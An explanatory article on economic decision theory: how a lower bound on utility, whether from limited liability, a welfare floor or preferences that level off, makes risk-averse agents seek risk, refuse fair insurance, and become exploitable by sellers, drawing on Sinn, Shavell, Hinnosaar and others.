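# Bounded negative utility and risk-seeking by agents that cannot cover their losses

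## What does it mean for an agent's losses to stop counting?

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes that an agent (a person, a firm, or anything else that makes choices) likes better. Some utility functions are bounded below, which means that they never fall below some finite number, however bad the outcome. Once things are bad enough for an agent with such a function, further losses can make them only slightly worse. Losses can also stop counting for an agent with ordinary preferences if somebody else bears them past a certain point. When a company with $1 billion in assets owes $2 billion in damages, its owners have already lost everything they put in, and another billion in damages costs them nothing.

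An agent's floor is the point below which further losses no longer lower its utility. Once its losses reach the floor, the agent has no reason to keep them from growing, and it may accept gambles that a cautious agent would refuse. Economists have analyzed this effect for insurance buyers, banks and traders. Philosophers have asked whether a rational agent's dislike of bad outcomes should have a limit.

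### Expected utility and attitudes to risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means choosing suitable means to one's ends. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the option with the highest total. Two of the four main challenges to the theory concern unbounded value and risk aversion.

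An agent's utilities come from its choices between lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose we raise the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller finds the lottery exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, we can assign utilities of 0 to Amsterdam, 3/4 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when this method works for a whole set of preferences. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must not run in circles. For any prospect ranked between two others, some lottery between those two must be exactly as good, and whatever two lotteries have in common must not affect the choice between them.

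Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would fit the traveller just as well, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant leaves all choices unchanged. The zero and unit of the scale are therefore arbitrary. If an agent's utilities all lie between 0 and 10, subtracting 1,000 from each makes every utility negative, but the agent behaves exactly as before. Rescaling can move a lower limit, but it cannot create or remove one. Whether a limit exists is a fact about the agent's preferences, and it is all that matters about negative utility for the question of floors.

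When outcomes are amounts of money, an agent's attitude to risk is reflected in the shape of its utility curve. Suppose an agent has $100 and its utility is the square root of its wealth. Someone offers it a coin flip to win $96 or lose $64.

- The agent ends with $196 or $36, which is $116 on average.
- The utilities of those two amounts are 14 and 6, which average 10.
- The utility of keeping $100 is also 10.

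So the agent is indifferent, even though the flip gains $16 on average. Its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values as much as the flip, is $100. If the prize were $90 instead of $96, the agent would refuse, even though the flip would still gain $13 on average.

The square root is a concave function, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the curve. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. By Jensen's inequality, when utility is concave, the average utility of any gamble is never more than the utility of its average outcome. In the coin flip, the average utility is 10 and the utility of the average, $116, is about 10.8. A convex function bends the other way and reverses the inequality. An agent whose utility is the square of its wealth would value the same flip at about $141, well above its average. Wolitzky's MIT lecture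 *Attitudes toward Risk* shows that an agent is risk-averse, with certainty equivalents at or below the expected value of every gamble, exactly when its utility is concave, and risk-loving exactly when its utility is convex. Linear utility gives risk neutrality.

A curve may also be concave over one stretch and convex over another. The agent then accepts or refuses a fair gamble (one with an average gain of zero) depending on which part of the curve the gamble covers.

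### Gross and net outcomes

*Kinked Utility and the Demand for Human Wealth and Liability Insurance* (Sinn, 1982) defines wealth, the variable on the horizontal axis of the utility curve, as possessions plus the present value of future earnings. It notes that wealth has a lower limit because nobody can lose more than they have. In developed economies the limit is usually higher, because laws and customs guarantee everyone a minimum living standard. Call the present value of that guarantee M, and let gross wealth V be what the person would have without it. Net wealth is then the larger of V and M. When V falls below M, somebody else bears the difference. After an accident, this may be the injured party, who goes without full compensation. When illness ends a working life, it is the welfare authorities.

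Under limited liability, an agent bears its losses only up to a set level, and others bear the rest. Under full liability, the agent would bear them all. Hans-Werner Sinn's German name for the principle is built from the initials of *Mehr als er hat, kann man ihm nicht nehmen* (you cannot take more from him than he has). His English name, the BLOOS rule, comes from the saying that you can't get blood out of a stone. *The BLOOS Rule/Gamble for Resurrection* applies the principle to the banks before the financial crisis, whose shareholders could expect high profits in good times and could never lose more than the capital they had invested.

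One can model the agent's choices by applying its ordinary utility function u to its net wealth, or by writing a new function for gross wealth, U(V) = u(max(V, M)), which equals u above M and is constant below it. Both methods give every option the same expected utility, so they predict the same choices, but they make the agent look very different.

Suppose the agent with $100 and square-root utility now has a floor at zero and is offered a coin flip to win $384 or lose $500.

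| | Win | Lose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross wealth | $484 | −$400 | $42 |
| Net wealth | $484 | $0 | $242 |
| Utility | 22 | 0 | 11 |

An average utility of 11 corresponds to a sure $121, so the agent prefers the flip to its $100. This certainty equivalent of $121 is cautious relative to the net average of $242 but risk-seeking relative to the gross average of $42, by which the bet loses $58 on average. The $200 difference between the two averages is the creditors' average loss. If the possible loss were $5,000 instead of $500, the agent's utilities would not change, but the creditors' average loss would rise to $2,450.

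An employer, like a creditor, can bear losses that an agent does not. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, consider a trader who runs enormous risks with a bank's portfolio. Even if a loss brings down the bank, the trader personally loses no more than the job and possibly a reputation. Armstrong and Brigo argue that the trader's true utility function should take pay as its input. Measured this way, the behaviour is perfectly rational, although it seems irrational when judged by the portfolio's profit and loss. The example also shows that an ordinary employment contract is enough to create a floor, even without bankruptcy law or the welfare state.

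### A floor in the preferences themselves

In all these cases the floor is external because others bear the excess loss. An agent can also have an intrinsic bound, because its own preferences level off. For example, a person who is fully liable for their debts might find owing $1 million and owing $10 million equally ruinous. Their utility would then be flat from −$1 million downwards, even though nobody else bears any of the loss.

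An observer cannot tell the two kinds of floor apart from an agent's choices alone. If two agents have the same utility as a function of gross wealth, they rank every gamble identically, whether the flat part comes from bankruptcy protection or from indifference to further losses. Armstrong and Brigo discuss a version of this problem, in which either irrationality or limited liability could explain why some people seem to seek risk when they face losses. They argue that regulators and risk managers should be prepared for this behaviour whatever its cause.

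An external floor and an intrinsic bound differ in who is worse off after a gamble fails. With an external floor, a creditor, an accident victim, an employer or a taxpayer pays real money. With an intrinsic bound, the person in debt bears the whole loss but doesn't count the last $9 million of it as a loss at all. An outside observer, or the same person ten years later, may well disagree. An intrinsic bound can also leave other people worse off. If a health minister's concern about deaths in an epidemic levels off at some number, the deaths beyond that number still happen to somebody. Forcing an agent to pay in full removes an external floor but doesn't change an intrinsic bound.

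### The range of possible outcomes

Whether a utility function has a lower limit depends on its domain, the set of outcomes it is defined over. The basic form of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes a finite list of outcomes. One of them must be the worst, so every utility function on the list has a lower limit. A lower limit is a real restriction only when outcomes can keep getting worse.

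A lower bound on utility does not by itself produce risk-seeking. The square root of wealth, for example, never falls below 0, but it is concave, so an agent with this utility function is averse to every gamble that keeps its wealth at zero or above. The logarithm is also concave on positive wealth, but it falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Sinn distinguishes these two kinds of function by their relative risk aversion, −x·u″(x)/u′(x), which measures how sharply the curve bends in proportion to wealth. It is 1/2 for the square root and 1 for the logarithm. If it stays at 1 or more as wealth approaches zero, the function has no lower bound there.

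An agent's only protection may be that it cannot lose more than it has. If its utility is logarithmic, being left with nothing is infinitely bad, so it will turn down any gamble with a positive chance of bankruptcy, however much of the excess loss its creditors absorb. The limit on its losses therefore does not put a floor under its utility. A guaranteed minimum wealth above zero does, because the logarithm of any positive amount is finite.

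Sinn thought bounded utility was the more realistic case for two reasons. First, an axiom of the economist Kenneth Arrow requires utility to be bounded. Second, Sinn derived from assumptions about psychology that relative risk aversion is below 1 if and only if people grow more risk-averse with age, as they often seem to. This second argument is an indirect way to establish how people value being penniless, and it depends on those assumptions.

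The square root function is undefined for negative gross wealth, so it has to be extended, and limited liability extends it as a flat line. The extended function is still bounded below but is no longer concave, because it turns upwards at zero. No strictly increasing function can be both concave on the entire line and bounded below. Whether this matters depends on the risk. Losing the ability to work can reduce future earnings only to zero, but damages owed to other people have no such limit. Sinn therefore concluded that without a state guarantee his results would hold only for liability risks.

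### Inside the flat region and across its edge

An agent is indifferent to risk, rather than risk-seeking, when every possible outcome lies in the flat region. Suppose the square-root agent has a gross wealth of −$400 and somebody offers it a coin flip for $100. It ends at −$300 or −$500, with utility 0 in both cases, so it has no reason to accept or refuse. The gamble has no well-defined certainty equivalent, because every amount at or below the floor is as good as the gamble. Sinn notes that a certainty equivalent makes sense only if at least one outcome lies above the floor.

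If the gamble instead offers a gain of $500 against a loss of $5,000, the agent accepts, because winning leaves it with $100 of its own and losing leaves it no worse off. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) observe in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that when wealth is certain to be at or below the liability limit, no gamble can make the agent worse off, whatever its attitude to risk.

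Risk-seeking in the strict sense appears in gambles with some outcomes above the floor and some below it, in the flat region. The flip to win $384 or lose $500 was one of these. If the stakes are a tenth as large, a gain of $38.40 against a loss of $50, the agent with $100 stays above its floor either way. Its certainty equivalent drops to about $89, less than the $100 it already has, so it refuses.

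Mu and colleagues prove a general version for a risk-averse agent under limited liability whose wealth is uncertain and has some chance of ending above the limit. They also assume that wealth has no chance of landing exactly on the limit and that utility has an upper bound. Under these assumptions, the agent will reject any gamble that loses money on average and has limited stakes, once the gamble is scaled down far enough. Limited liability helps the agent only if its wealth is close enough to the limit for the gamble to carry it across, and that becomes less and less likely as the stakes shrink. The benefit from limited liability therefore shrinks faster than the stakes do, while the average loss shrinks only in proportion to them. The proof requires the gamble to lose money on average, and a small fair gamble can still be acceptable.

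A floor on wealth changes an agent's behaviour when the agent can choose how much risk to take. *Risk-Taking Behaviour With Expected Utility and Limited Liability*, by Gollier, Koehl and Rochet, finds that a guaranteed floor raises a risk-averse person's optimal exposure to risk.

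## Why does a floor make a risk-averse agent seek risk?

Sinn showed in his 1982 paper that a risk-averse person with a floor under their wealth may refuse insurance even at a fair price, which is a premium equal to the average loss. Without the floor, they should always want insurance at that price because it removes risk. The person's utility curve for gross wealth is flat below the guaranteed minimum M and concave above it, so it has a kink at M, where the slope jumps from zero to a positive number.

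The risk-seeking comes from the kink in the utility function at M. A straight line from a point on the flat part to a point on the curved part passes above this kink. The line's height shows the expected utility of gambles between those two points, so wherever the line is above the utility function, the person prefers the gamble to receiving its average for certain.

Sinn named the principle the BLOOS rule in 1983, when his German dissertation appeared in English. In *Risk Taking, Limited Liability and the Competition of Bank Regulators*, Sinn (2001) calls the resulting behaviour an artificial type of risk-loving. He considers it basically the same as what later authors called gambling for resurrection, in which an agent near its floor takes the largest risk it can find.

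### The price of full cover

Suppose an agent has wealth of 100, M is zero, and utility is the square root of net wealth. The agent has a 10% chance of causing an accident and owing damages of L.

If L is 100, the agent without insurance has a 90% chance of keeping 100 (utility 10) and a 10% chance of ending with nothing (utility 0). Its expected utility is 9, the same utility as having 81 for certain, so it would pay up to 19 for full cover. The fair price is 10, so the insurer can charge up to 9 more to cover its costs and make a profit.

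If L is 400, the uninsured agent still ends with either 100 or nothing, so it will still pay at most 19 for insurance. But the fair price has risen to 40.

| Possible loss | Most the agent will pay for full cover | Fair price |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7.84 | 6.40 |
| 100 | 19 | 10 |
| 190 | 19 | 19 |
| 400 | 19 | 40 |

The agent refuses fair insurance once the possible loss exceeds 190. When the possible loss is 400, its certainty equivalent is 81, which is below its average net wealth of 90 but above its average gross wealth of 60. The agent therefore looks risk-seeking only when measured against gross wealth.

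The agent's price of 19 consists of 10 for its own average loss and 9 for relief from uncertainty. The insurer's price of 40 consists of the same 10 plus 30 for damages that the accident victim would otherwise have absorbed. The agent gets nothing for that 30, which is more than the 9 it would pay for relief from uncertainty, so it refuses the insurance. Posey and Thistle (2017), in *Large Losses and Equilibrium in Insurance Markets*, compare this part of the premium to a fixed fee that a customer must pay before buying any useful cover. They describe the fee as the probability of loss times the part of the loss that the customer would not otherwise pay, which is 30 here. Their formula, p(l − b), where l is the loss and b is the wealth that bankruptcy law protects, would instead give 40. This appears to be a slip, since the formula also includes the 100 that the agent would have paid itself.

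The problem also arises for insurance against losing one's earning capacity, which Sinn calls human wealth insurance. For example, a worker might have no wealth except future earnings worth 100, live in a country that guarantees everyone 25, and face a 10% chance of an illness that ends their career. Without insurance, the worker's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, the same as from a certain 90.25. The worker would therefore pay at most 9.75 for full cover, but the fair price is 10, so they turn it down. The problem is rare in property insurance because a person whose house burns down still has their future earnings, which are usually worth more than the guaranteed minimum.

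### Why a little cover is worse than none

So far the agent could only insure the whole loss or none of it. Sinn also lets the agent choose what share of the loss to insure. Call the share θ, the agent's initial wealth A and the probability of loss p. The premium is π × p × θL, where π is 1 if insurance is fair and higher if the insurer adds a markup. After an accident, the agent's gross wealth is its initial wealth minus the premium and the uninsured part of the loss:

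A − πpθL − (1 − θ)L

Cover is useful to the agent only if this amount is above M. Setting it equal to M and solving for θ gives the critical degree of coverage:

θ* = [1 − (A − M)/L] / (1 − πp)

For a loss of 400 at a fair premium, θ* is (1 − 0.25)/0.9, or about 83%. An agent with less cover than this loses everything after an accident, just as it would without insurance. The premium it paid only increases the share of the damages that the victim recovers.

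| Share insured | Premium | Wealth without an accident | Net wealth after an accident | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 50% | 20 | 80 | 0 | 8.05 |
| 83% | 33.33 | 66.67 | 0 | 7.35 |
| 100% | 40 | 60 | 60 | 7.75 |

As cover increases, expected utility falls until the critical point and then rises, so it has local maxima at no cover and full cover. In this example, no cover is better. With a possible loss of 150, the critical share is only 37%, and full cover (9.22) is better than none (9). But even this agent would rather have no insurance than a policy covering 40% of the loss, which gives it an expected utility of 8.93.

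When insurance costs more than the fair price, the upper maximum moves below full cover, as it would for anyone who is risk-averse. Suppose the loss is 150 and the insurer charges 30% more than the fair price. The agent's best policy covers about 75% of the loss and gives an expected utility of 9.01, compared with 9 for no insurance and 8.97 for full cover. An insurer that offered only full cover would lose this customer. Sinn concluded that markets for these kinds of insurance are more likely to work when buyers can choose their degree of coverage, although even then demand may be too low.

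The upper maximum can also disappear if the markup is high enough, because expected utility then keeps falling beyond the critical point and the agent buys no insurance. The agent also buys none if the premium for full cover alone would reduce its wealth to M. In the example, with a fair premium and a 10% chance of loss, this happens when the loss reaches 1,000. Whatever the premium, the agent never chooses a positive share below θ*.

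### A critical level of assets

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) found a similar threshold in a study of accident law. Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they cannot pay in full the damages they are liable for. Shavell imagines an injurer with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. If this person bought full liability insurance at a fair price, 70% of the premium would pay for damages they would never have paid themselves.

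His Remark 2 concerns a party that has a fixed probability of being liable for a loss larger than its assets and can buy any amount of cover at a fair price. A risk-averse party buys no cover if its assets are below a critical level and full cover if they are above it. A risk-neutral party never buys any, because it would pay no more than its own average loss and the fair price is always higher.

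A risk-averse party buys either full cover or none. If it buys any, it must buy enough to have something left after an accident, since otherwise the premium is wasted. Once it has that much, additional cover moves money, at a fair price, from the state in which it is richer to the state in which it is poorer. A risk-averse party wants to continue until it is equally well off in both, which means full cover.

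Shavell then compares full cover with no cover. With full cover, a party with assets y has a certain utility of U(y − pL). Without cover, its expected utility is (1 − p)U(y), because U is zero when it has nothing. If y is just enough to pay the premium, no cover is better, since full cover would leave the party with nothing whether or not a loss occurred. If y equals L, the party bears its whole loss and full cover is better. Between these levels, extra assets raise utility faster with full cover than without it, so the two options are equally good at exactly one level of assets. For the square-root agent facing a 10% chance of losing 400, that level is about 210.5.

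An agent that gets slightly richer can therefore go straight from no insurance to full insurance. Sinn contrasts this with Jan Mossin's 1968 result on property insurance, in which people buy less cover as they grow richer because wealth makes them less averse to a given risk. With a floor, the poorer person may go without cover because so much of the loss would fall on somebody else.

The all-or-nothing result depends on losses having only one possible size. *Limited Liability and the Demand for Coinsurance by Individuals and Corporations* (Bergesio, Koch-Medina and Munari, 2021) confirms the result in that case for both risk-averse individuals and risk-neutral firms. Shavell notes that when losses vary in size, partial cover may well be the best choice.

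### What moves the threshold

Sinn lists five factors that determine whether a person will pay the fair price for insurance: the person's degree of risk aversion, the probability of the loss, the size of the loss, the person's initial wealth, and their guaranteed wealth. A table can show how each factor other than the size of the loss changes the largest loss that the example agent will insure at a fair price.

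| Change to the example | Most it will pay for full cover of a ruinous loss | Largest loss it will insure at a fair price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 190 |
| More risk-averse (utility is the fourth root of wealth) | 34.39 | 344 |
| Loss has a 20% probability | 36 | 180 |
| Initial wealth is 200 | 38 | 380 |
| Guaranteed minimum is 25 | 9.75 | 97.5 |

A more risk-averse agent will pay more to escape uncertainty, so it tolerates a larger charge for other people's losses. If utility is logarithmic and M is zero, the agent buys full cover however large this charge is, provided it has some money left after paying the premium. A guaranteed minimum makes the agent less willing to pay, because it reduces the amount the agent can lose and makes the worst case less bad.

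Posey and Thistle show that, for given wealth and a given loss larger than wealth, people insure only if the probability of loss is below some threshold, although one might expect them to be keener to insure against likely losses. The part of the premium that covers other people's losses rises in proportion to the probability. The amount the square-root agent will pay to remove uncertainty rises more slowly, and starts to fall once the probability passes 50%. This agent buys fair insurance for losses of up to 2 − p times its wealth, where p is the probability of loss. With wealth of 100, it insures a loss of 150 if the probability is no higher than 50%, but refuses fair cover for a loss of 200 or more at any probability.

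This can cause problems for insurers who cannot tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones. In the standard theory, they offer low-risk customers a cheap policy with limited cover, and high-risk customers choose to pay more for full cover. Posey and Thistle consider the case where the high-risk customers' probability of loss is above the threshold, so that full cover at their own fair price is too expensive for them. To stop them from taking the cheap policy, insurers must limit its cover so much that it is no use to low-risk customers either. If enough of the population is high-risk, nobody buys insurance. The journal version, *Large losses and equilibrium in insurance markets*, adds a group of people for whom bankruptcy and default are costly, and some people then always buy cover.

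Ordinary accidents can cause losses larger than a household's wealth. Posey and Thistle cite a median net worth of $68,828 for American households in 2011 and an average cost of $126,000 for an injury in a car crash in 2009. But net worth leaves out future earnings, which count as wealth in Sinn's model unless the law protects them from creditors.

Sinn cites California doctors as evidence that people do refuse such insurance. Many dropped their malpractice insurance in the early 1970s, after courts began to award much larger damages and premiums rose in response. Sinn argues that this could not have happened if the doctors' utility had been concave over all levels of gross wealth. The example fits his model, but it would be more convincing with figures on premiums and awards, because doctors with no floor might also have dropped their insurance if premiums rose by more than expected damages.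 Sinn also points out that many countries have made liability insurance compulsory but leave most property insurance to the market, which suggests that their politicians expected voluntary demand for liability insurance to be too low.

### Cover for the agent's own share

Insurers might seem able to solve the problem by covering only the agent's own share of the loss. In the example with a loss of 400, that share is 100. The fair price for covering it would be 10, and the agent would pay 19.

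Sinn replies that no such contracts exist, because the injured party has the first claim on any payout. Suppose the agent pays 10 for a policy that pays out 100, and then causes damage of 400. The victim takes the 100 and the agent's remaining 90, and is still short by 210. The agent is left with nothing, just as it would have been without insurance. The policy would protect the agent only if the law let the agent keep the payout while the victim went without full compensation. In the case of the sick worker, the state would have to keep paying welfare to somebody whose insurance had already lifted them above the guaranteed minimum.

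Insurers sell policies with an upper limit on the payout. *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules* (Huberman, Mayers and Smith, 1983) suggests that these limits exist because bankruptcy law gives policyholders limited liability. A limit lets the agent insure the losses it would have to pay itself while spending less on cover for losses that would bankrupt it anyway, though the limit leaves the agent's own share of a ruinous loss unprotected.

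*Optimal insurance design under limited liability* (Bergesio, Koch-Medina and Munari, 2025) derives the contract a policyholder with limited liability would choose if contracts could take any form. That contract fully insures some losses and leaves others uninsured. For example, suppose the square-root agent has a 10% chance of owing 64 and another 10% chance of owing 400.

- With no insurance, its expected utility is 8.60.
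- Full cover for the smaller loss alone costs 6.40 and raises expected utility to 8.71.
- Full cover for both losses costs 46.40 and lowers it to 7.32.

Oddly, such a contract pays nothing after the worse accident. An ordinary policy with a limit of 64 would pay 64 after either accident, so it would cost 12.80, and the agent would rather have no insurance. Bergesio and colleagues find that if both the payout and the policyholder's uninsured loss must increase with the size of the loss, the best policy has a deductible and an upper limit.

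The floor can even make insurance against moderate losses unusually attractive. *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules With Policyholders' Limited Liability and Background Risk* (Hofmann, Häfen and Nell, 2019) shows that when welfare supports people after a ruinous loss, the premium for smaller losses may be better than fair. In the example, the agent would have nothing after the larger accident anyway, so having spent 6.40 on the premium makes no difference to it in that case. It therefore gives up 6.40 only 90% of the time, or 5.76 on average, while the policy pays out 6.40 on average. This gives the agent good reason to insure against moderate losses, but that insurance doesn't compensate the victim of the ruinous one.

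### Why the people at risk do not pay for caution

An agent that refuses fair insurance passes up a deal that could benefit everyone. With a possible loss of 400, full cover would leave the agent with a certain 60, but going uninsured is worth 81 to it, so it would agree to insure if somebody paid it 21. The potential victims would gain 30 on average if the agent were insured, so they could pay the 21 and still come out ahead.

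Sinn explained in 2001 why such deals may be impossible. A nuclear plant or a driver can harm many people, and each of them would rather let the others pay. Airline passengers and people who take a new drug deal with the company directly, but they cannot observe how much risk it is taking. A lender may already have signed a long-term contract that leaves the borrower free to choose a riskier strategy afterwards. Sinn thinks this last problem is less important for banks, because most of their borrowing is short-term and lenders who could see what a bank was doing would soon demand a higher interest rate. The bank would then no longer gain by taking too much risk. But he thinks lenders usually cannot see enough to do this, because even members of a bank's supervisory board find it hard to keep track of its risks.

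## Must a utility function that is bounded below be risk-seeking somewhere?

A utility function that is bounded below cannot be concave everywhere if losses can grow without limit and at least some gains matter to the agent. An agent with such an intrinsic bound must therefore prefer some gambles to receiving their average outcome for certain, even though it bears all its own losses. The agents in the insurance examples, by contrast, take risks because somebody else pays for their worst losses.

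### The proof

Let u be an increasing utility function on the whole real line. It may have flat stretches, but it is not constant, so there are two amounts a < b with u(a) < u(b). The straight line through these two points on the graph has a positive slope:

s = [u(b) − u(a)] / (b − a)

Suppose u is concave. Then at any x below a, the curve cannot be above this line. If it were, a straight line from the curve at x to the curve at b would pass above the curve at a, which concavity forbids. So for every x below a,

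u(x) ≤ u(a) − s(a − x)

The right-hand side falls without limit as x falls, so u does too.

Suppose an agent has a concave utility function, and losing the last $100 of its wealth lowers its utility by one unit. Each further $100 loss must then lower its utility by at least one more unit, and a thousand such losses must lower it by at least a thousand units. *Preferences over all random variables* (Assa and Zimper, 2017) notes this result and its counterpart for convex functions, which have no upper bound unless they are constant.

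A function that is bounded below and not constant therefore cannot be concave. Some straight line between two points on its graph passes above the curve, so the agent prefers a gamble between those two outcomes to receiving the gamble's average for certain.

We can also construct such a gamble directly. Suppose that winning a certain prize would add g to the agent's utility, and that no loss, however large, could subtract more than D. If the agent loses with probability p and otherwise wins the prize, it is sure to accept when (1 − p)g is greater than pD, which means when

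p < g / (g + D)

Because this condition does not depend on the size of the loss, we can pick a small enough p and then make the loss as large as we like. The agent therefore accepts some fair gambles and some that lose money on average. This holds at any level of wealth at which the agent still has something to gain.

The logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises from 0 towards 1. It is convex when x is negative and concave when x is positive. An agent at x = 2 has a utility of 0.881. It refuses a fair coin flip to win or lose 1, which has an expected utility of 0.842. But it accepts a 95% chance of winning 1 against a 5% chance of losing 19, which is also fair and has an expected utility of 0.905. The agent would still accept if the possible loss were 190, although the gamble would then lose 8.55 on average.

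But the risk-seeking can be very hard to find. Take the function 1 − e^(−x), which is concave everywhere, and replace it with a flat line below x = −19. For an agent at 0, winning 1 raises utility by 0.632, while the worst possible loss lowers it by about 178 million. The agent would risk that loss to win 1 only if the probability of losing were below about 3.5 in a billion, and at those odds the gamble is fair only if the loss is more than about 280 million. In gambles with no outcome below −19, the agent behaves exactly as it would without the floor, so an observer could watch it for a lifetime without seeing it accept a fair gamble.

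### Why gains are different

A concave function can be bounded above, because its curve cannot get steeper as it rises but can level off. For example, 1 − e^(−x) stays below 1 however large the gain, but it has no lower limit for losses and is about −22,000 at x = −10. So an agent that is risk-averse in every gamble can find very large gains hardly better than large ones, but it cannot treat losses the same way.

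| Function | Outcomes | Bounded below | Bounded above | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−x) | All | No | Yes | Concave |
| e^x | All | Yes | No | Convex |
| 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | All | Yes | Yes | Convex, then concave |
| √x | Zero and above | Yes | No | Concave |
| x/(1 + x) | Zero and above | Yes | Yes | Concave |

The last two functions can be both concave and bounded below because their outcomes stop at zero, so the line in the proof stops there too. To cover negative outcomes, Assa and Zimper extend x/(1 + x) below zero as x/(1 − x), which levels off at −1 and makes the agent risk-seeking over losses. Extending it with a straight line of slope 1 would have kept the curve concave but removed the lower bound.

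The graph of the square root utility function is vertical at zero, so any concave extension to negative wealth would have to fall to minus infinity as soon as wealth dropped below zero. An agent with this utility function must therefore either treat every debt as infinitely bad or seek risk in some gambles.

Assa and Zimper's main result concerns an agent that can compare all gambles, including those with such extreme outcomes that they have no average. The agent's preferences also must not jump when a gamble changes only slightly. If such an agent maximizes expected utility, its utility must be bounded above and below, since otherwise some gambles would have an infinite or undefined expected utility. The agent therefore cannot be risk-averse everywhere. The debate over bounded utility is partly about whether a rational agent needs to be able to compare all gambles.

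### What a seller could extract

Other people can profit from an agent that accepts huge losses. Suppose a buyer's utility can never fall by more than 1, and a seller offers them a good worth 0.011 in utility. The buyer gets the good for free with a probability of 99%, but has to pay a sum T with a probability of 1%. The chance of a free good is worth 0.99 × 0.011, or 0.0109, and the chance of having to pay lowers expected utility by at most 0.01, so the buyer accepts however large T is. The seller's expected revenue is 0.01T, which is $10 if T is $1,000 and $10,000 if T is $1 million.

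Hinnosaar (2016), in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers*, shows that a seller's profits have no limit exactly when the buyer is asymptotically risk-loving, meaning that u(−T)/T approaches zero as T grows. The utility lost per dollar then becomes negligible for very large payments. Every utility function that is bounded below meets this condition, and so do some that are not, such as one where paying T lowers utility by √T. A concave function never meets it unless it is constant, because the line in the proof keeps the utility lost per dollar from falling below s in the limit.

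Suppose the good adds 0.01 to a buyer's utility, and paying T subtracts a cost that depends on the buyer. The highest probability of payment the buyer will accept is 0.01 divided by that cost. Multiplying this probability by T gives the seller's expected revenue:

| Payment T | Cost is T/(1 + T) | Cost is √T | Cost is T | Cost is e^T − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |
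| 10,000 | 100.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |

Only the first buyer has bounded utility. With the second, the seller must reduce the probability of payment as T rises, but the payment rises faster than the probability falls. The third buyer is risk-neutral and pays the same on average at every T. The fourth buyer is risk-averse and dislikes large payments so much that the seller does best to avoid them.

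Hinnosaar proves that profits are unbounded if and only if buyers are asymptotically risk-loving. If they are not, every dollar they pay lowers their utility by at least some fixed amount ε on average, so no buyer will agree to an expected payment of more than the good's utility divided by ε. The asymptotically risk-loving condition also covers essentially all proposed versions of prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point and misjudge small probabilities.

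The offer in the example is a lottery, and gambling laws might prohibit it. Hinnosaar shows that a seller could achieve the same thing through an auction with no random element in its rules, because the uncertainty comes entirely from the other bids. The highest bidder gets the good and pays T if the second-highest bid is close to the winning bid, and nothing otherwise. Losing bidders pay nothing.

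For example, suppose two bidders each value the good at between 0 and 1 in utility, with all values equally likely. Paying any large sum lowers their utility by 100. The seller announces that a winner who bids b must pay T if the other bid is above b − b²/200.

- If the other bidder bids their true value, a bid of b wins with probability b.
- It leads to a payment with probability b²/200, which costs b²/2 in expected utility.
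- A bidder with value v therefore expects vb − b²/2, which is highest when b equals v.

So each bidder does best by bidding their true value. Even a bidder with the highest possible value has only a 0.5% chance of having to pay. The seller's expected revenue is T/300, or $10,000 if T is $3 million.

The threshold in this example depends on the bidders' values and preferences, which a real seller would not know. Hinnosaar shows that the seller can instead set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the winning bid. There is then an equilibrium in which bidders adjust their bids and the outcomes are the same.

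Real buyers have limited money, so Hinnosaar concludes that in practice the seller's profit depends mostly on buyers' budgets rather than on how much they value the good. A legal maximum on payments would limit the damage, but a regulator would have to know what goods are worth to avoid blocking legitimate sales of valuable ones. Hinnosaar knew of no seller who used such an auction, and the result is better read as a worst case than as a description of a market.

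Budgets matter even more when the floor is external. Hinnosaar mentions bankruptcy and the social safety net as possible reasons for bounded utility. But a buyer whose losses stop counting at bankruptcy has nothing left to pay by then, so the seller would never collect the rest of T. To extract more, the seller needs a buyer who still has money when further losses stop mattering to them, such as a rich buyer with an intrinsic bound or a trader spending an employer's money.

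### Making a gamble larger

In *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024) study an agent offered larger and larger multiples of the same gamble. They set the utility of the agent's present position to zero. The agent is sensitive to large losses if, for any gamble with some chance of a loss, there is a multiple above which it always refuses.

An agent with the utility function 1 − e^(−x) accepts a coin flip to win 1 or lose 1/3, but refuses it when both stakes double. By contrast, an agent with $100, square-root utility and limited liability can refuse a coin flip at small stakes but accept it when the stakes are ten times larger. It would even accept a 1% chance of winning $1 million against a 99% chance of losing $1 billion.

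Herdegen and colleagues prove that an agent is sensitive to large losses if and only if the ratio of the utility of a loss to that of an equal gain, u(−x)/u(x), falls to minus infinity as x grows. Their theorem applies if multiplying a gain by a factor greater than one never multiplies its utility by more than that factor, which is true of any utility function that is concave for gains.

To see why this is necessary, suppose that losing x never lowers utility by more than some fixed multiple k of the amount that gaining x raises it. Then the agent will accept a gamble that wins x with probability k/(1 + k) and loses x otherwise, however large x is. If the ratio of utility lost to utility gained grows without limit as x increases, even a tiny chance of losing x outweighs the chance of winning x once x is large enough.

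| Where utility is bounded | Example | u(−x)/u(x) for large x | Sensitive to large losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below only | Square root with limited liability | Approaches 0 | No |
| Above only | 1 − e^(−x) | Falls without limit | Yes |
| Both sides | Logistic curve, starting from 2 | Approaches −7.4 | No |
| Neither side | x | Always −1 | No |
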